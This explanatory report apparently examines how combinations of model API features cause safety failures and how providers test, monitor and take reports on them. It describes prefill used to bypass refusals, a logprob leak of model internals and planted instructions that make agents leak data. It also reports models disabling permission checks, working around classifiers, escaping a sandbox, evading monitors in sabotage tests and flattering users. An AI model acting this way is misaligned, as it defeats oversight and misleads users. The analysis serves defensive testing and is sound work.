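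The architecture worked in commercial products. According to the project's page, *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team took two months to deliver eleven advanced features for the first customer trial of AT&T's CallVantage service, which later had 100,000 customers. The team also built AT&T's internal teleconferencing system. These are the builders' own figures, and there is no comparison with another method.

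*Composing Features and Resolving Interactions* (Hay and Atlee, 2000) criticises arranging features in a fixed line. Features have to react one after another, so an earlier feature can stop an important event from reaching a later one. Engineers must specify which messages each feature stops, and may have to revise those decisions when they add a feature. An architecture also can't stop one feature from violating another's constraints, such as a rule that nobody may put an emergency call on hold.

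Hay and Atlee's alternative lets features run side by side. When their proposed actions conflict, the system uses priorities to choose a compatible set. A stricter version also blocks any action that would break any feature's rules.

Atlee's 2014 comparison is fairer to the fixed order. A fixed order has the great advantage of settling conflicts nobody has discovered, but it may settle them the wrong way, and engineers have to work out the order again for each new feature. Letting engineers specify only the priorities they want makes their intentions clearer, but then someone has to find the remaining conflicts.

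Parts of a model API already run in a fixed order, from computing the scores to sampling a token. OpenAI in effect fixed the logprobs problem by reporting logprobs from before the bias is applied. A fixed order helps less with thinking blocks, because the developer edits the conversation between requests, outside the provider's software. It also doesn't prevent leaks from an agent that has private data, a stranger's instructions and a way to send information out, because the leak happens even when the agent's steps run in their intended order.

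### What the remedies cost developers

Developers' posts show what can go wrong after a change but not how often, because people whose programs still work have little reason to post.

After Anthropic ended prefill, some users of Google's Antigravity tool lost money, though the fault may well have been in Antigravity. In the forum thread *Bug*, one user whose sessions failed partway through had spent 130 credits without getting any useful output, and another reported losing 500. Others suggested clearing the conversation, breaking a large task into smaller ones, or sending a short message such as "continue" so that the conversation ended with the user's words. In June 2026, a user in the thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* met the same error and could not tell whether Anthropic had changed its API or Google had changed its requests.

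In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had given no deprecation period, during which the old feature still works but developers know it will be removed. Developers with prefills scattered through a large program needed time to replace them all.

Separating logit bias from logprobs removed one way to measure the probability of particular words. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer wanted the probabilities of labels such as "Arts" and "Sports", including labels too unlikely to appear in the API's list of top tokens. Another participant replied that OpenAI had disabled this use. The suggested substitutes were only partial. Limiting the reply to a fixed set of labels can bring most of them into the list, but it works less well when a label takes several tokens or when many labels begin the same way.

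The same participant found that logit bias had stopped affecting replies, and later traced this to requests that also set temperature or a similar sampling option. This seems to be a separate fault, but the developer suspected that OpenAI might have done it on purpose. Once a provider restricts a feature, customers have trouble telling restrictions from bugs.

Logprobs themselves have also become less available. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return logprobs for up to 20 top tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and access for those two models also depends on the settings. Google returned logprobs on Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Hsiao gives no reasons for these changes, so they may not be part of the remedy for the 2024 leak.

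Some developers may manage well without logprobs. Hsiao asked models to judge texts and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, after warning them about overconfidence and having them argue both sides. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.1% with a simpler prompt to 3.3%. On the newer OpenAI models, confidence measured this way also worked better than logprobs on subjective questions. A program that sorts emails into complaints and enquiries could use the same method to decide which ones need a person. The method suits older models less well. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.3% under the longer instructions, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly.

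Preserved thinking, Anthropic's check that nobody has edited the conversation before a thinking block, can require developers to use more tokens and do extra programming. Anthropic expects the most common cause of trouble to be programs that shorten long conversations themselves. It offers to shorten them on its own servers instead, and it lets developers add or remove tools without editing earlier messages, but both features were still in beta in late 2026. Dropping the affected thinking blocks uses extra output tokens, so Anthropic advises developers to do this only while they update their software.

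Output from Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million tokens, so a turn costs 10 cents more if Claude has to write 5,000 extra tokens because it has lost its earlier reasoning. On the other hand, an unedited conversation lets the API reuse text it has already processed, from a cache. Reading 100,000 tokens of conversation costs 40 cents at the ordinary rate and 2 cents from the cache, so some developers who rewrite their programs will pay less.

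### Repairs that cause another interaction

Soon after Anthropic ended prefill, other software began altering requests to keep old programs working. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), from Agno, which makes a framework for building AI agents, describes one such change from April. If a conversation ends with the model's message and the model doesn't accept prefill, Agno adds a user message at the end so that the request goes through without the developer having to do anything.

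However, the model now answers a new message instead of continuing its own. Suppose a program supplies an opening curly bracket and adds the model's reply after it. If the model starts a new record with its own bracket, the combined text begins with two and is not valid JSON. The API call succeeds, and the failure appears later in the developer's program.

A tool that adds a message to satisfy the rule on prefill, then omits it from the next request, can fail the later check on thinking blocks. Anthropic lists inserting a message for one turn and later removing it as one cause of such errors.

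ProAndMax's repair has the same weakness. It replaces each prefill with an instruction in the system prompt to begin the reply with those words. If the words change between turns, so does the system prompt, which the check on thinking blocks also covers. ProAndMax reported that the output was the same as before, but that holds only when the model follows the instruction. The instruction is safer than a prefill because the model can still decline.

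Even the fix for an error can depend on another feature. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the API can drop affected thinking blocks for the developer only when up-front reasoning is on. When it is off, the developer must either leave the conversation unedited or remove the blocks in their own code.

Developers' own fixes can also make a problem worse. When reasoning is off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its text, where no software runs it, and may also include internal tags in the reply. Anthropic found that instructing the model not to reason, which a developer might do to stop the tags, makes them more common.

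A remedy therefore belongs on the provider's list of features, along with the assumptions it depends on. If an API has twelve features, adding one optional setting creates twelve new pairs of features. The provider can't test every program that alters requests on the way to its API, but it can try a few widely used ones before a change takes effect.

### What outside researchers lose

Researchers use some of the same features to look for problems in models. In *AuditBench* (2026), AI agents investigating models with hidden behaviours could prefill the models' replies. When Anthropic closed prefill to everybody, that included researchers doing this kind of work.

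*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports how many safety tests were lost because models did not support prefill. Eight of its test instructions depended on the feature, including one for detecting signs of power-seeking. Among the models tested, only Claude Haiku 4.5 supported it. The researchers dropped the eight instructions for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, leaving 149. The dropped instructions concerned how a model continues a reply that someone else has started.

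*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 75 combinations of model and provider for prefill support. To pass, a combination had to continue an unfinished sentence correctly in all three attempts, and only 23 did.

Logprobs have research uses that a model's stated confidence cannot replace. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect unannounced changes to a model by sending a short fixed prompt and tracking the logprobs of a single token. At the time, logprobs were available from 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) studies how invalid information in a model's context affects the actions it chooses. Its main test needed scores that closed APIs did not return, so the researchers ran a weaker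 version on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Researchers can instead use open models, which let them control the software, but the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models. Vetted access is a compromise. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access for outside evaluators, linked to the requirements of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

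Existing programmes may not solve the problem. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten that give academics or nonprofit researchers access to AI models or computing. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. Six of the ten awarded credits, which pay for requests but do not by themselves restore a withdrawn feature.

Researchers may also need permission from their own institution after a provider approves their access. Lavinda won a workspace for 25 people and asked a university's technology department for permission to use it, but 18 days later had received only an automatic ticket. This is one case, described by the person waiting, and the delay was at the university. Still, a provider that wants to count vetted access as a remedy can't tell from the number of awards how many researchers can do the work.

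Researchers also care whether a restriction is visible. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, natolambert objected to a safeguard that quietly made a model less useful for AI research, and would have lost less trust if the restriction had been open. The complaint was about a model's behaviour, but it also applies to API features. If an API ignores a setting instead of returning an error, a researcher may not notice and may publish a wrong result.

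### Restricting the interface or changing the model

Restricting the interface works immediately, and the provider can check that it works. An API that rejects every prefilled request will reject it however it is worded. Testing a trained model cannot give the same assurance.

People who prefer to change the model can reply that a restriction doesn't fix the underlying weakness, just as ending prefill didn't fix shallow safety training. Restrictions also burden developers and researchers who did nothing wrong.

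A third option is to change nothing, the position Finlayson and colleagues took on the 2024 leak. This is reasonable when a leak reveals a model's width, but much harder to defend when it reveals a password in a thinking block.

How much each approach can achieve depends on the failure.

| Failure | Changing the model | Restricting the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and logprobs reveal part of the model | No help, because the software returns the numbers whatever the model has learned | Made the leak much more expensive |
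| Edited conversations reveal hidden reasoning | Might help, but there is no published measurement | Works for the models and accounts that the check covers |
| Prefill gets past a refusal | Worked well in a test on one small model | Works where the API rejects prefill |
| A fine-tuned model misbehaves in a code-like format | Further training removed most of the problem | Little help, because a user can ask for the format in ordinary words |
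| An agent sends private data to a stranger | Not reliable so far | Works if the agent loses one of the three abilities, but the task may need all three |

The provider has to change the interface to stop leaks through returned data. Retraining is the better lasting remedy for refusals that prefill can bypass, and restricting prefill can protect users until the retrained model is ready. Testing whether the new training affects more than the first few tokens requires writing the start of the model's reply and seeing how the model continues it. If the provider closes prefill to all customers, only its own staff can run that test, unless it reopens the feature for approved researchers.

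## The release decision, and checks after release

Anthropic still tests prefill on its own models, although it had already closed the feature to customers on Sonnet 4.6. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefill and to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards at release, and for most people outside the company it is the main evidence of what the provider tested.

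### What a reviewer can verify

Nobody can confirm before release that a model is safe in every configuration. A reviewer who did not build the features can still check some narrower facts:

- The provider's inventory covers every setting in the API reference and everything the API returns.
- Each pair that the filter marked has a test result or a written reason for skipping it.
- Server logs show that both features took effect during the tests.
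- The tests used the version of the model that customers will get.
- Somebody set the highest acceptable failure rate before seeing the results.
- A named person can switch the combination off after release, and has practised doing it.

OpenAI corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's published health results 19 days after release because it had run the original tests with an incorrect setting.

Almost any result can look acceptable if the provider hasn't set a limit on the failure rate in advance. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests. Scores rise a little with each model, and Anthropic then judges whether the new model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement this time but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

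Anthropic and OpenAI both separate the people who test from the people who decide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes specialist teams that test for dangerous capabilities and another team that criticises their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which safeguards the model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

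These procedures start from a model and its capabilities, so a team that adds a tool to a model already released may not trigger them. The provider therefore needs a separate rule for new features. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, found that each was strongest in different areas, and used the highest score from any of them in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. A provider could treat settings the same way and base its decision on the least safe configuration it tested rather than the default.

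### What the system cards report about settings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model in several set-ups. For the main tests with harmful requests, OpenAI ran the model without the safeguards that surround it in its products. It also attacked the model directly, which it notes measures only one layer of protection. Other tests added elements such as images alongside text, safety signals from earlier conversations, or connected plugins through which the model can act. In the plugin tests, OpenAI judged the model's actions as well as its text.

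Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through instructions planted in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, but about two attacks in a thousand still worked. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of planted instructions, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. Such tests no longer help to compare models, but providers have good reason to keep running them privately, because they can still show whether a change to the search tool or the function interface has broken something.

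Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic states in each section which version it tested. It measured resistance to planted instructions separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. It also found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, improved how the model handled harmful requests. Anthropic reports the same for Claude Opus 5, based on a direct comparison between claude.ai and the API without a system prompt. Developers who send requests without those instructions therefore can't assume they will get the same results as Anthropic did on claude.ai.

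Sometimes the model itself changes the configuration. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model had started subagents (further copies that work on part of a task) with permission checks switched off, and had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored replies, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A test plan that lists only the settings a developer can choose would miss them.

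The Opus 4.6 card describes an interaction between two API settings: one lets Claude decide how much to reason about a request, and the other, called effort, makes long reasoning more or less likely. Anthropic presents this as a way for developers to balance cost, speed and quality, not as a safety matter. OpenAI treated a similar setting in GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra computing power on each request, as a possible safety matter. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised the system card, OpenAI relied mostly on tests of the ordinary GPT-5.5 but tested the Pro version separately where the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

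The main chapters of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) cover types of risk, such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the report also has sections on outside testing and monitoring after launch. A reviewer may need more than one document for smaller releases. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach, so the reviewer has to work out whether features have changed since the earlier card.

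The summaries that open the two September cards from OpenAI and Anthropic give no results for structured output, logit bias or customers' fine-tuned models. They also don't compare using two features together with using each alone. The companies may still have run such tests, since the summaries leave out most of what is in the cards and companies don't publish every test. But a customer can't count an unpublished test as evidence. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the Astra card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

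### What should reopen the decision

A release decision goes out of date quickly as the provider adds features. OpenAI lists 35 changes to its API for September and October 2026 and labels 28 of them as features. Many, such as new billing options, have little to do with safety, but a provider that starts with 12 on/off features and adds only one a month has 24 after a year, which raises the number of pairs from 66 to 276.

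The table gives six of OpenAI's changes from 2026 and what a provider should check after a change of that kind.

| Date | Change | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | GPT-5.2 runs about 40% faster, with the same weights | Rules that act on tokens, such as required formats |
| 29 May | Many organisations' prompts stay in a cache for 24 hours by default | Safeguards that assume shorter storage |
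| 1 June | Amazon begins selling OpenAI models, with features that vary by region | Which features and safeguards work through Amazon |
| 25 September | OpenAI fixes a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and Luna process images | Earlier results from tests with images |
| 30 October | Developers can replace the list of tools during an agent's session | Limits that the provider applied when the session started |
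| 17 November | GPT-6.2 treats edited conversations and standing instructions differently | Tests that edit a conversation or rely on those instructions |

Only the June and October changes gave developers a new option. The others altered something developers were already using, so a provider that retests only when it launches a feature would miss them. After the September fix, OpenAI advised developers whose programs use images to rerun their own evaluations.

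A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's "chat-latest" always points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replaced the model behind it in October and November. A developer who tested a combination in early October could have been using a different model by the end of November without changing any code. OpenAI recommends its named model families for products.

A provider can release a new model and a new feature on the same day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new model along with an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. If the new model in fast mode did worse than the old model, a tester would need results for the new model at normal speed to tell which change was responsible.

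The inventory keeps retesting manageable. When the provider adds a feature, it adds one row and runs the filter on that row against all the others. A new model requires more retesting, because every earlier result describes a model that customers no longer get. For a new reseller, the provider can repeat a small set of tests through the reseller's interface, starting with whether the interface rejects forbidden combinations and passes on refusals. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reports that the company can now improve models without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that it can repeat often. OpenAI also uses slower expert reviews to check that those tests measure the right things.

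OpenAI added two appendices to the Astra card in September 2026, one on GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the 22nd and one on dots, its always-on agents, on the 29th. Dots run on Astra, which OpenAI had already assessed, so the second appendix is an example of a provider publishing new safety information because of what it had built around an existing model.

### The sycophancy failure of 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more prone to flattery. For example, OpenAI had begun to reward replies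 that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The case is only an analogy to API features, because most of the changes were to training and developers could not switch any of them on or off in a request. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without each change.

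OpenAI tested the changes together before release. It ran its usual tests on the finished model and tried it with a small share of users, and the results looked good. But none of the tests that could have blocked the release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. In the notation of the mailing-list example, OpenAI had tested F₁ ⊕ F₂ but had not written down ψ. The company later decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could stop a release even when the measurements were good. Testers of API combinations should also be able to stop a release over such concerns, since a list of safety requirements will always be incomplete.

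### What the law requires after a change

Among the main AI rules, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to treating a new feature as a reason to reassess a model's safety. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to update their risk report when they have grounds to believe a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, access to additional tools, and new ways of building the model into other systems. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the reassessment before releasing the change.

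California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a framework that includes how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely decide for themselves when a modified model needs a report. Adding an API feature usually doesn't change the model's weights, so a company could reasonably argue that it doesn't modify the model.

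New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and agreed amendments bring it close to the Californian law.

These rules are mainly about disasters. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an agent sent one company's customer records to a stranger, the harm would fall far below that threshold, as would the harm from most published failures of combined features. Other laws, such as data protection law, may apply to such a leak, but they do not specify which settings a provider should test together.

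OpenAI keeps its legal commitments partly separate from its own policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the European and Californian requirements, while its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A reviewer at OpenAI may therefore have to check under both frameworks whether a change reopens the release decision. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for the European and Californian rules.

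### Catching interactions in a running service

Telephone researchers also tried to catch interactions during live calls. Calder and colleagues sort these methods by who controls the call and where the needed information comes from.

A feature manager is a program that monitors events in a telephone network and controls which features may respond. In the simplest versions, engineers give it a table of known conflicts. For example, if a customer has call waiting active, the manager finds the conflict with call forwarding on busy in the table and blocks the forwarding. The table needs an entry for every pair of features, and someone has to supply the information for each new feature, which is difficult when competing companies own the features.

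Simon Tsang and Evan Magill ran each feature alone in a closed test network and recorded its behaviour as a "signature", so they did not have to write the tables by hand. The manager then used the stored signatures during live calls. The researchers could also record signatures for old systems without documentation, because they only had to observe what each system did.

Dave Marples and Magill went further and built a manager that needed no advance information. When more than one feature responded to the same event, the manager treated this as an interaction. It tried out the possible outcomes, undid them, and chose one by a fixed order of priority. This would catch call waiting and call forwarding both responding to a second caller, but it would miss many leaks, where each feature handles its own event correctly and the harm comes from the result.

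In negotiation, the features exchange proposals until they find an outcome all of them can accept. They can do this directly or through a negotiator, or leave the decision to an arbitrator. In another version, they write to a shared "blackboard", where each can read and change what the others have posted. One team had the features score each possible outcome from 0 to 100, and the system carried out the highest-scoring one.

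Mitel used the blackboard method in a commercial product called MediaPath. Calder and colleagues found no other industrial implementations except an experimental platform called Touring Machine. The methods added work to a system that had to respond instantly, and many needed expensive changes to the network. Resolving a conflict well in the middle of a call was also hard, because little information about the features was available then. The reviewers speculated that companies weren't more interested because engineers had managed to deal with most problems at the design stage.

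Many of the methods resolved a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues thought this might be sensible, since a call is cheap and a clever resolution could confuse people more than a dropped line. The same reasoning works for a chatbot's reply, which the user can request again, but less well for an agent that has already sent half a batch of emails.

Model providers have an advantage over the telephone companies because requests already pass through servers they control, often with classifiers in place. OpenAI monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company for signs of misalignment, and reports that this takes significant computing power. However, in tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI deliberately pushed the model to hide in those tests, so they don't show how often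 it would evade monitoring in ordinary work.

### Logging by combination

Signatures suggest a practical method for an API. Tests before release already give the provider a failure rate for each feature alone. If the provider records which features each live request used, it can look for combinations that fail more often than expected from those rates.

For each request, the provider needs to record the exact model version, the features that took effect, the tools available, any speed setting, and the company that sold the access. It also needs to record the outcome, such as a normal reply, a refusal by the model, a stop by a classifier, an error, or a flag from a monitor. It doesn't need to keep the text of the conversation. Since June 2026, OpenAI has given developers a dashboard that groups blocked requests by end user, which helps them find customers who are misusing a product. Grouping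 the same requests by configuration would help the provider find bad combinations.

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and its monitors flag 0.1% of them, or 10,000. One rare combination of features appears in 1,000 of the requests, and the monitors flag 0.3% of those. That is three flags a day instead of the one expected at the ordinary rate, and nobody would notice two extra flags among 10,000. If the provider counts flags for that combination separately over 30 days, it will see about 90 instead of the expected 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

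A high flag count for a combination is a reason to run a controlled test, but it doesn't show that the combination caused the flags. Developers who use an unusual combination may have unusual customers, who might trigger as many flags with any settings. A low count can also mislead if the combination produces a format that the monitor handles poorly.

Flags do little to catch leaks like the one from logit bias and logprobs, because every reply in that case looked harmless. To catch such leaks, the provider should count requests. One account making millions of calls with the same two features would stand out, but an attacker could avoid this by spreading the calls over hundreds of accounts. If a reseller such as Amazon holds the records of requests made through its service, the provider has to agree with the reseller in advance on which counts it will receive.

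### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders found most of the published failures of combined features, so a provider needs a way to receive their reports. Some outsiders work with the provider before release. Anthropic gives outside evaluators several versions of a model, with and without its safety training. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published an account of it.

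Everyone else has to report flaws through disclosure programmes and bug bounties, which pay for reports. Whether a bounty covers combinations depends on how the company defines a valid report. If a report must identify a fault in a particular component, combinations are excluded, because each feature works as designed. A company can include them by defining a valid report as one that shows a harmful result, however many features it takes to produce it.

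Recent bug bounty programmes tend to define eligible reports by the harm an attack causes. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as ordinary security flaws. It accepts reports of planted instructions that make an agent leak private data or take a harmful action, and of replies that expose proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, also covers unauthorised actions and stolen data, but directs complaints about harmful text elsewhere. Several of the published feature combinations would fit these descriptions.

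OpenAI's programme also requires an attack with planted instructions to work at least half the time. The rule saves staff from investigating results that nobody can reproduce, but it excludes rare failures. A combination that leaks data in 8% of attempts would not qualify, although an attacker could keep trying until it worked.

Matthew Green warned about a flaw involving thinking blocks but had no serious way to exploit it. A bounty programme can reasonably decline to pay for a flaw that hasn't been shown to cause harm. The provider should still add the broken assumption to its inventory, because the next feature might turn the flaw into a leak.

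The report form should have fields for the model version, the account type, every setting in use, and the result with each feature switched off in turn.
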